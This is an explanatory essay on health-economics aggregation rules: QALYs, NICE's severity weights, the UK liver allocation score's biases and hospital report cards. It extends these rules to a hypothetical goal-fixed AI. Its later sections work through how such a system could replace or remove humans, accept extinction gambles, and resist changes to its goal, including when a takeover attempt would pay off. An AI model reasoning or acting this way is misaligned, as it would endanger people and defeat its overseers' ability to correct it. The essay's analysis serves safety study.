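Suppose £600,000 can pay for treatment A for 60 patients or treatment B for 20 different patients, who are more seriously ill.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| Patients treated | 60 | 20 |
| QALYs gained by each | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Total QALYs gained | 30 | 24 |
| Average gain, patients treated | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Average gain, all 80 patients | 0.375 | 0.3 |
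| Total, with B's gains weighted by 1.7 | 30 | 40.8 |

Treatment A produces more health in total and on average across all 80 patients. Treatment B has the better average among the patients treated, but that average excludes everyone the budget didn't cover. A manager could maximise that average by treating only the patient with the most to gain and leaving the rest of the money unspent.

Weighting gains by severity is a better reason to choose B. Any weight above 1.25 on the gains of B's patients is enough to favor B, because 24 × 1.25 = 30.

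In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth buying. For many years its acceptable range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the UK government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices. Treatment A costs £20,000 per QALY and treatment B £25,000, so NICE could recommend both, although the budget in the example covers only one.

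Since 2022, NICE has also used a severity modifier, a form of priority weighting. It compares the QALYs patients can expect under current care with those they could expect without the disease. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and the proportional shortfall is the fraction lost. NICE uses whichever shortfall gives the higher weight.

| Weight on QALYs gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
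|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 | Below 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 0.95 or more |

A 30-year-old who would have 20 QALYs ahead of her without the disease and has 1.5 with it loses 18.5 QALYs, which gives a weight of 1.7. An 80-year-old can't lose that many, but one who would have had 5 and now has 0.2 loses 96% of them and also gets a weight of 1.7. If the weight depended only on the number of QALYs lost, the oldest patients could never qualify for it.

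The extra weight takes health away from other patients. *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold* (Claxton et al., 2015) estimates that the health service produces one more QALY for roughly every extra £13,000 it spends on existing care. If it pays £30,000 for a QALY from a new drug, it gives up about 2.3 QALYs elsewhere. With a weight of 1.7, it can pay up to £51,000 and give up about 3.9 QALYs. Economists dispute the estimate, but if it is roughly right, the threshold lowers the population's total health, and the patients who lose out are hard to identify.

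### Disability and age

Suppose a treatment would give ten more years of life to either of two people. One is in full health and the other has a disability with a quality weight of 0.7. The first would gain 10 QALYs and the second 7, so saving the disabled person's life counts for less on this measure.

One reply is that NICE assesses a treatment for everyone with a condition and doesn't rank individual patients. This helps less if the condition itself is disabling, because then all the patients who would benefit have a lower weight. Another reply is that the public tends to rate disabilities as worse than disabled people do, so the weights should come from people who live with the condition. Suppose that raises the weight from 0.7 to 0.9. Extending a disabled person's life is then worth nearly as much as extending anyone else's, but curing the disability adds only 0.1 QALYs a year instead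 of 0.3, and would add none if the weight were 1.

The problem with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is that a single number determines both the value of extending a life and the value of improving it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US research group, also reports the equal value of life years gained, which separates the two. This measure gives every added year the same value, whatever the patient's disability, and measures improvements in quality as the QALY does. But it also gives a drug that adds ten years in severe pain as much credit for those years as one that adds ten comfortable years.

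US law reflects the objectors' view. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. When Medicare negotiates drug prices, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars it from using evidence in a way that values extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life less than extending someone else's. A 2024 federal regulation went beyond Medicare, prohibiting organisations that receive federal health funding from denying or limiting treatment on the basis of a measure that discounts added life because of disability. None of these rules provides another method for comparing treatments.

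Some people also object that QALYs discriminate by age, because saving a 20-year-old's life usually gains more of them than saving a 70-year-old's. The economist Alan Williams defended favouring the young with the "fair innings" argument that someone who dies at 20 has missed out on a normal span of life, unlike someone who dies at 80. The UK's system for allocating livers favours older patients, even though one would expect an objective measured in years of life to favour younger ones.

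### How the liver score estimates benefit

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the UK's active waiting list for a liver, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and the centres chose recipients mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how a working group set up in 2013 looked for the allocation method that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it.

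The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains to patients the three goals the health service considered for allocating donated livers. Allocating by need gives the liver to the sickest patient, who may not live long after the operation. Allocating by utility gives it to whoever would live longest with it, so the sickest may die waiting. Allocating by benefit gives it to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

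The working group recommended allocating livers by transplant benefit. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the scheme's developers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The developers then simulated different allocation rules on a separate set of patients, and the benefit rule performed best.

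The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the two predictions over five years. If $P_1(t)$ is a patient's chance of being alive $t$ days from now with the transplant and $P_0(t)$ is the chance without it, then

$$\text{score} = \int_0^{1826} \left[P_1(t) - P_0(t)\right] dt,$$

which is the expected number of extra days alive within 1,826 days. The developers chose five years because they had data for that period and not for longer ones.

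The score applies only to livers from donors whose brains have died, about half the supply, and patients with sudden liver failure come first. The scheme sets aside about a tenth of the remaining livers, by random draw, for patients with less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

### Why a five-year limit favours older patients

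Suppose three patients, with invented prospects, could receive the same liver:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 62 | Aged 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 14 | 4 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27.5 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Gain within five years | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The liver goes to the 68-year-old if the target is need, to the 30-year-old if it is utility or lifetime benefit, and to the 62-year-old if it is five-year benefit. Five-year benefit puts the 30-year-old last. The 30-year-old and the 62-year-old would both survive the full five years with a transplant, so the score ranks them only by how soon they would die without one.

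A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years". Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the objection in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They add that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is about 4.5 years for most groups. Because this figure varies so little between most groups, the score mostly measures need in practice.

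*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of age by calculating the score's predictions from synthetic data and the records of patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The older and younger groups had the same median severity on the standard UK scale but very different scores.

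| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant but by only 26 days in survival with one. Nearly all of the older patients' advantage therefore comes from the prediction that they would die sooner on the waiting list. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become extremely ill to score that high.

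Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. For instance, patients leave the list when they get a transplant, so the records don't show how long the sickest of them would have survived without one.

### Measure, horizon and aggregation rule

The age effect could come from the measure of benefit, the five-year horizon or the rule for combining patients' gains. The three-patient example can distinguish between these possible causes.

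The horizon matters most, but a small extension would not put the 30-year-old ahead. The 62-year-old's gain is 1.8 years larger for any horizon between 2.5 and 14 years, because both patients would still be alive with a transplant. The 30-year-old moves ahead only when the horizon reaches 15.8 years.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* provides some evidence of how a longer horizon changes real patients' estimated gains. It compares patients who had a transplant with patients who didn't, over a period long enough for recipients under 30 to survive an average of 12.57 years. Patients aged 30 to 49 gained 6.43 years and those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30, so the older group no longer had an advantage. Patients under 30 gained only 4.93 years, partly because those without a transplant also lived relatively long, and patients over 70 gained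 3.67. Doctors chose who got a transplant, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect, but they suggest that counting more years would bring the young level with the middle-aged rather than far ahead.

Measuring benefit in QALYs instead of life-years would help the 30-year-old somewhat. Suppose life on the waiting list has a quality of 0.5 and life after a transplant 0.8. Over five years, the 30-year-old gains 4 − 1.25 = 2.75 QALYs and the 62-year-old gains 4 − 0.35 = 3.65. The gap shrinks from 1.8 life-years to 0.9 QALYs because the 30-year-old would spend longer being ill, which lowers a patient's priority under the existing score. In PSC Support's *NLOS*, patients describe that time as "years lost" and "just existing". The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults.

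With a fixed waiting list, maximising total benefit and maximising average benefit lead to the same choice, but giving extra weight to the worse off could change who gets the liver. Under the five-year score, the 30-year-old gets it only if their gain is weighted more than 1.72 times as heavily as the 62-year-old's. But it isn't obvious which of them is worse off. Without a transplant, the 62-year-old would die sooner, while the 30-year-old would die at 32, after a much shorter life. Weighting by current prospects favours the older patient even more, and weighting by whole lives favours the younger.

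### Patients with liver cancer

In the first three years of the UK's liver allocation scheme, excluding its suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) report in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that these patients were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they died or deteriorated. To find out why, the researchers added a tumour to simulated patients without cancer and changed nothing else. The patients' scores fell because the model predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant.

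Narayanan and colleagues point to the developers' use of separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to a different group of people. Patients with cancer may have been healthier in other ways. Each formula could look reasonable on its own, so the absurd prediction appeared only when someone ran the same patient's data through both.

However, low scores for cancer patients aren't always a mistake. In *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, most patients with this cancer gained between 0.12 and 1.96 years of life from a transplant over five years. Most patients without it gained between 2.48 and 3.45 years, because their livers were failing faster. A perfectly accurate score would therefore often rank cancer patients lower. The published version uses one model for both groups, which at least avoids switching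 formulas when a patient develops a tumour.

Surgeons also defended the UK score. A reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues summarises their reply in *The Lancet*, which appears to be *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to the comment, the surgeons argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns, and that the scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list. These points can justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but they don't justify predicting that a tumour prolongs life.

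### The authority's reply and the redesign

In 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, and quoted a liver specialist who said that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority for a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, denied that no one under 40 could get a liver this way. Its spokesperson said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and 285 through other routes.

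These figures refute the claim that young adults can't get a liver through the score. They don't show whether young adults wait longer or become sicker first. Less than a third of the transplants in this age group came through the score. TechInformed, citing the BBC, reports that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The score may not have caused the whole gap, since younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info.

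The authority has changed the model twice. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that when statisticians tried to update it, they got unexpected results and found that much depended on which year's patients they used as the baseline. New estimates took effect in October 2022, partly to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 the authority stopped the model from using whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

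Evidence that the scheme saves lives has also become less clear. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplant didn't worsen. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) covers a longer period. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The scheme introduced the score at the same time as it replaced regional allocation with national allocation, and the pandemic disrupted several later years, so this comparison can't show how much the score itself helped or harmed patients.

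PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), a joint statement by patient charities, said that independent experts should check the algorithm and that the authority should explain it openly. A committee was reviewing the scheme at the time. PSC Support's September 2025 response to a draft describes recommendations for a score based on need that would include quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted factor. The recommendations also include an appeals process and a tool for calculating the score.

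The capped score was already mostly measuring need, so moving from benefit to need would change the goal less than it seems. The larger changes would be to how age is used and what counts as need. The committee had finished by December 2025, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-authored both critical analyses by Attia and colleagues.

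### When hospitals publish their death rates

The liver score ranks patients already on the list. Hospitals can also improve their average results by choosing whom to treat, and the best evidence that they do comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass operations. The states adjusted these "report cards" for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse.

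In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared changes among elderly Medicare patients in the two states with changes elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They looked separately at patients who had a bypass and at everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on, but hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack, so the second group shows what happened to patients whether or not they had surgery.

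After report cards were introduced in New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients there were healthier than the trend elsewhere would predict. Their hospital spending in the year before admission, a rough sign of earlier illness, fell by about 4% to 5% in relative terms. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, with the extra operations going to healthier patients. Sicker patients benefited from being more likely to end up at hospitals suited to them. But overall, treatment cost more and heart-attack patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

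In theory, risk adjustment removes a surgeon's reason to avoid sick patients, but it fails if the surgeon can see differences in risk that the formula misses. Suppose the formula assigns each of ten patients a 6% risk of death, but the surgeon can tell that five have a 3% risk and the other five a 9% risk. If he operates only on the first five, his expected death rate is half the predicted rate, although he is no better at surgery.

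Hospitals can also change the data that go into the formula. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that risk-adjusted deaths had fallen by 41% in three years. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) replied that hospitals had started recording many more risk factors. The share of patients listed with chronic lung disease, for example, had risen from 6.9% to 17.4%. Recording more illness raises the predicted death rate, so the adjusted rate falls even if the same number of patients die.

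Other studies disagree about whether sick patients lost access. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found no increase in older New Yorkers leaving the state for a bypass, and deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. But the death rate counts only people who had the operation, so it would also fall if surgeons turned away the sickest. Dranove and colleagues' figures for all heart-attack patients are better evidence on this question, because a hospital can't improve them by refusing to operate.

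### Choosing patients by risk or by benefit

People who build machine-learning systems to decide who gets scarce help face the same choice between need and benefit. Many of these systems are trained to predict who will do badly without help, because ordinary records are enough for that. Predicting who will benefit requires estimating how the same person would fare with and without treatment.

Suppose a clinic can give a preventive programme to 100 people. In a high-risk group, it would cut the chance of a hospital stay from 60% to 55%. In a lower-risk group, it would cut the chance from 30% to 15%. Choosing patients by risk would prevent 5 hospital stays, while choosing them by benefit would prevent 15. A planner who gives priority to high-risk patients should still choose the lower-risk group unless they value preventing a stay in the high-risk group more than three times as much as preventing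 one in the lower-risk group.

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials in several fields to compare choosing people by risk with choosing them by benefit. Choosing by benefit did much better when they gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, so that it could estimate benefits accurately. This held even when the estimates were biased, and even for a planner with a strong preference for helping people at high risk. When the model had to predict benefits from people's characteristics alone, as a real system must, the advantage of choosing by benefit could shrink considerably, because the trials had too few participants to show reliably who gained most.

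There is even less evidence for liver allocation, because the score's developers used registry records, in which doctors had decided who got a transplant. A score based on need only has to predict survival without a transplant. That prediction is easier to check, but it was also the one that was wrong for patients with cancer.

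## What a capable system would do under each rule

An AI system far more capable than current ones might be able to raise total or average well-being by choosing who exists, much as a hospital can raise its average results by choosing whom to treat. The best outcome under either rule could then be disastrous for humans. Suppose a system has one of these rules as its only goal, can't change that goal, and can create and remove minds. No current system is like this, and developers would presumably add other constraints, but the simplified case shows what those constraints would have to prevent.

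In the New York Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and concludes that the human population should fall to zero. That goal leaves out well-being, but a system that maximises well-being can still change the population to do so. Hibbard notes that Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also takes up the problem of a machine changing the number of humans.

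### Filling the world with good lives

Suppose the system has 1,000 units of energy a year. Keeping one human alive at level 8 takes 100 units, and running one digital mind at level 2 takes 1 unit. (Whether software could have any well-being is a separate question. The examples here assume that some of it does.)

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten humans | 80 | 8 |
| Five humans and 500 digital minds | 1,040 | 2.06 |
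| 1,000 digital minds | 2,000 | 2 |

Under the total rule, the system would do best by replacing all humans with digital minds, because a unit of energy produces 2 units of well-being in a digital mind and 0.08 in a human. Even digital minds with a well-being of only 0.1 would produce a higher total than humans, 100 compared with 80, so the system might fill the world with lives barely worth living. Humans would be replaced only because they need more energy per unit of well-being. If energy were unlimited, every human with a good life would add to the score.

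The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what size of mind would produce the most well-being. Suppose a mind that costs $c$ units of energy has a well-being of $c^{\beta}$. The system can run $1000/c$ of them, for a total of

$$\frac{1000}{c} \times c^{\beta} = 1000\,c^{\beta - 1}.$$

The total is highest with vast numbers of the smallest minds that can feel anything if $\beta$ is below 1, and with one giant mind if $\beta$ is above 1. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be an odd coincidence if minds of human size were the best use of resources.

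The average in this example is $c^{\beta}$, which rises with $c$ for any positive $\beta$, so it is always highest with a single mind that uses all the energy. With $\beta$ at 0.5, that mind has a well-being of only 31.6, while a thousand small minds have a total of 1,000. The average rule still favours the single mind because the small minds have an average of 1.

### Removing whoever is below average

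If five people have well-being levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the mean is 6. Removing the two people below the mean raises it to 8. The person at 6 is now below the mean, and removing them raises it to 9. Removing the person at 8 then leaves one person and a mean of 10.

Whether the average rule favours killing depends on the period it covers. Suppose Ann would live for 80 years at level 8 and Ben for 80 years at level 4. If the system averages over whoever is alive now, killing Ben at 40 raises the score from 6 to 8. If it averages lifetime well-being over everyone who ever lives, Ben still counts after he dies. Killing him at 40 cuts his lifetime total from 320 to 160, and the average of his and Ann's totals falls from 480 to 400. A lifetime average removes the direct reward for killing people with good lives ahead of them, but it still rewards preventing the birth of anyone whose lifetime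 total would be below average.

Neither version protects humans from being outclassed. Suppose ten AI systems each have a well-being of 100 and live alongside 1,000 humans who each have a well-being of 8, with plenty of resources for everyone.

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AIs and 1,000 humans | 9,000 | 8.9 |
| Ten AIs alone | 1,000 | 100 |

A system following the total rule would keep the humans, but one following the average rule, applied to whoever is alive now, would favour a world without them, because removing anyone below the average raises it. It would remove even a human at 99. Choosing the average rule to avoid a universe of mass-produced minds may therefore lead to a universe with only ten minds.

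With a lifetime average, the system can't remove the 1,000 humans from the calculation, but it can make their effect small by adding AIs. Creating 9,000 AIs at 100 brings the average to 90.8, and creating 99,000 brings it to 99.08. In the second case, humans are 1% of those counted, so cutting all of them from 8 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.08. If the resources this frees can run another 10,000 AIs at 100, the average ends up slightly higher than before, at 99.09. The outcome looks much like the one under the total rule.

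### Sharing resources with a super-beneficiary

In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Russell listed them among the problems of weighing human preferences in slides for a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute. Shulman and Bostrom consider "monster" pejorative, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

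"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, and some of these would raise the total without raising the average. Fast copying and low living costs increase the number of minds a given budget can support, which raises only the total. More intense pleasures raise both. So do desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist, if well-being consists of satisfied desires. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human could fit a thousand years of experience into one calendar year, which raises the average per mind but not the average per year experienced.

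Humans can lose resources to super-beneficiaries even if the population stays fixed. Suppose 100 humans and one machine share 10,000 units of resources. A human with $r$ units has a well-being of $\sqrt{r}$, and the machine with $r$ units has a well-being of $k\sqrt{r}$. Total well-being is highest when an extra unit would add the same amount of well-being whoever received it, which happens when the machine has $k^2$ times as many units as each human.

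| Machine's efficiency, $k$ | Each human's share | Machine's share | Each human's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 9.95 |
| 10 | 50 | 5,000 | 7.07 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9,901 | 0.995 |

The number of individuals is fixed at 101, so the average rule makes the humans exactly as poor as the total rule does. If 0.99 units isn't enough to live on, the humans die.

The rules that favour the worse off do better here. The result of the product rule doesn't depend on the scale of any individual's numbers, so $k$ has no effect and each of the 101 gets 99 units. Maximin gives the machine almost nothing, because it needs so little to reach everyone else's level of well-being.

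These rules don't protect the humans when there are many digital minds. Suppose that instead of one machine with $k = 100$ there are 10,000 digital minds with $k = 1$, each no better than a human at using resources. The sum, the product and maximin all give everyone an equal share of 0.99 units. This is the same amount that the single machine left each human.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two cases. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, then give rapid reproduction as the first way to become one. The distinction matters for choosing a rule, because a system following the average rule wouldn't create the 10,000 ordinary minds, which would lower the mean from about 10 to about 1. But if somebody else has already created them and the system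 can't remove them, it has to distribute resources as it would under the total rule.

Shulman and Bostrom show that ordinary political principles run into the same problem. If a state pays a basic income to everyone, including digital minds, rapid copying could push an equal payment below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans, since the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. The state would have to favour humans or restrict copying, and a similar restriction on human reproduction would seriously infringe liberty. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people would probably accept such limits if they could have a baby every few minutes.

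### How much risk each rule accepts

A system that maximises expected total well-being can favour almost certain disaster. Suppose ten billion people live at level 7, and the system could take a gamble that would either create a million times as many equally happy minds or kill everyone. With a chance of success $p$, the gamble's expected total is higher if

$$p \times 7 \times 10^{16} > 7 \times 10^{10},$$

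which is true for any $p$ above one in a million. The system would accept a 99.999% chance of extinction.

The required chance falls as the possible population grows. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) repeats Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, but warns readers not to take the number too literally. If the population were that large, a chance of one in a quadrillion would be enough.

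A system that maximizes expected total well-being can go wrong even without astronomical prizes. If it is repeatedly offered a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the population and a 49% chance of extinction, it accepts every one, because each bet multiplies the expected total by 1.02. After ten bets the expected total is 22% higher, but the chance that anyone is alive is about 1 in 840.

Under the average rule, doubling a population at the same level of well-being gains nothing, so the system turns down the first bet. If average well-being is 7, can't go above 10, and counts as 0 after extinction, the system accepts even the best possible gamble only when the chance of success is above 70%. Accepting a nearly 30% chance of extinction is still a dreadful gamble to take with ten billion lives, but a very large population no longer makes a tiny chance of success attractive.

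The upper limit on well-being matters as much as the averaging. If an AI's well-being could reach 7 million, the average rule would also accept odds of just over one in a million for the sake of that one AI. The limit also gives little protection when people are badly off. If the current mean is 1, the system will accept an almost 90% chance of extinction in exchange for a slightly more than 10% chance of raising the mean to 10. Sakamoto's rule, which passes the total through a function with an upper bound, also limits how much risk a large number of beings can justify, but without averaging.

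Average well-being is undefined after extinction because the mean of an empty population is 0/0. If a programmer handles the error by dropping empty populations from the calculation, extinction carries no penalty, and the system would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a world at 10, with extinction otherwise, to a certain 7. An average over everyone who has ever lived is always defined, but extinction may hardly change it. With 100 billion dead people at 4 and ten billion living people at 7, the average is 4.27. If extinction halved the lifetime well-being of everybody alive, the average would fall only to 3.95.

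### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist correction

Suppose a system ranks outcomes by a score $V$ and its developers want to change this to $V'$. If they leave it alone, it will carry out the plan $x$ that scores highest on $V$. If they change it, it will carry out the plan $x'$ that scores highest on $V'$. Because $x$ is the best plan by $V$,

$$V(x) \geq V(x').$$

The change can therefore never improve the outcome by the standard the system uses now, and it makes the outcome worse whenever $x'$ scores lower on $V$. This is true for the total, the average or any other score, and it doesn't require the system to fear death or value itself.

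The system would still let people correct its mistaken beliefs about what makes humans happy, because this would make it better at maximising $V$. It would also accept being switched off if its successor would score higher on $V$. But it has reason to resist a change to $V$ itself, which is the correction people would want most if they had chosen the wrong rule.

How strong the reason is depends on what the system could gain by resisting and what it could lose. Let $V_0$ be the score if it submits, $V_1$ the score if it resists successfully, and $V_2$ the score if it resists and fails. If resisting fails, the outcome is worse than submitting, so resistance is worthwhile when the chance of success is above

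$$q = \frac{V_0 - V_2}{V_1 - V_2}.$$

Suppose again that ten billion people live at 7. If the system submits, their lives go on as before. If it resists and fails, the conflict kills everyone, which scores 0 under both rules. If it succeeds, a total-maximising system could create a million times as many minds at 7, and an average-maximising system could raise the mean to 10. Resistance is worthwhile under the total rule if the chance of success is above one in a million, and under the average rule if it is above 70%.

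An average with an upper limit therefore gives the system much less reason to attempt a reckless takeover, but it gives little protection against a quiet one. If failure would make things no worse, $V_2$ equals $V_0$ and $q$ is 0 under both rules, so any chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. Russell proposes giving up the fixed goal and making the machine uncertain about the true objective, so that it has a reason to defer to people.

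The argument applies only to systems that plan around a stable goal. Bentham's Bulldog points out that current AI systems lack consistent preferences over time, and training a chatbot doesn't give it the goal of protecting total or average well-being. But developers are trying to make systems more reliable over long tasks, and a system that pursues one task consistently for months is closer to the kind the argument describes.

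### Would utilitarians let AI replace humanity?

A public dispute about these extreme cases arose in September 2026. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that total utilitarianism among people who build AI endangers humanity. The site's author page, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists the essay under his name. Hendrycks is the site's editor-in-chief and also directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the site.

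The essay argues that if AIs can be sentient and turn resources into happiness more efficiently than humans, the total rule recommends giving them everything. It adds that many influential people at AI companies hold or lean towards total utilitarian views, and so might accept a risk of human extinction to create a vast, happy population of AIs. For instance, they might release AIs that could take control, even though the public had voted to keep humans in charge.

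The conclusion about the total rule is correct, as the energy example shows, provided that nothing else constrains the system. Shulman and Bostrom reach it themselves. They write that from "a simple utilitarian perspective", once super-beneficiaries exist, people should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. This is their account of what one theory implies, and they go on to compare three policies:

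- 100% of resources to humans
- 100% to super-beneficiaries
- 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three ways to divide future resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. The paper favours the third. By the total rule, it is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it is perhaps 90% as good as getting everything themselves, because advanced technology could make 0.01% of future resources worth far more than everything people have today.

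AI Frontiers describes this split as leaving humans in a terrarium, and argues that utilitarians forced to choose one side would almost certainly choose the AIs. The total rule does imply that choice, but Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend it. They suggest the split partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality, and say that protecting human property and privileges could be defensible even if it isn't optimal in theory.

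The split is advice for people. A machine with the total as its fixed goal wouldn't follow it, because 100% would give a higher total than 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom admit that the harder task is to stop one side from trampling on the other later.

Splitting resources between humans and AIs can also be a far larger sacrifice under the average rule. Suppose ten billion humans with a well-being of 9 live alongside AIs with a well-being of 100. With $10^{15}$ AIs, including the humans lowers the average by about 0.0009. With only ten billion AIs, it lowers the average from 100 to 54.5. The loss under the average rule depends on humans' share of the population, not their share of resources.

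The essay's evidence about people at AI companies is weaker than its argument about the total rule. The evidence is largely their connections to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and the impressions of one researcher, Andrew Critch. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. Many effective altruists are utilitarians, but belonging to the movement is poor evidence that someone would act on utilitarianism's most extreme conclusion. According to the essay itself, perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

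One commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum discussion of the essay, objects that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs may have no well-being or may be miserable. This is a good practical reply, since nobody should replace humanity on a guess about what software feels. But it makes humanity's survival depend on what we learn about AI well-being. If strong evidence appeared that AIs were blissful, the total rule would again favour them.

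The same commenter objects that the essay treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, when slave owners also found the conclusions of impartiality unwelcome. The comparison has some force, but ending slavery didn't require anyone to argue that slave owners should cease to exist. One can block replacement by rejecting impartiality between persons, or by keeping it and denying that creating new happy beings can make up for destroying existing ones.

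Another commenter argues that wanting a happy AI civilisation is no reason to rush, because a badly aligned system won't maximise anyone's well-being, including its own. Someone replies that such a system might pursue its own well-being very effectively.

An AI Frontiers essay suggests that as AI research becomes automated, the US government could block utilitarians' influence at AI companies. A ban on giving any powerful system the unconstrained goal of maximising total well-being would address the danger more directly than targeting people's beliefs. The ban would also need to cover average well-being, which the essay sets aside, because maximising the average can favour a world without humans too.

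### Eigenism

The essay's preferred alternative comes from Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*. An eigenist agent weights each individual's well-being by how closely that individual is connected to it:

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\, w(i).$$

Here $u$ is the agent's "pattern", meaning the memories, values, relationships and projects that make it what it is, and $c_u(i)$ is the fraction of this pattern that individual $i$ carries. The formula gives egoism if $c_u$ is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, and the total rule if $c_u$ is 1 for everyone. A parent shares far more of her pattern with her child than with a stranger, so she may put her child first, but strangers still count.

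To calculate $c$, Hendrycks treats the pattern as a set of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. Two friends who share a private memory each get half the credit for it, and a billion people who speak the same language each get almost none for the language. Because copies of a mind also split the credit, copying it a thousand times doesn't multiply its importance.

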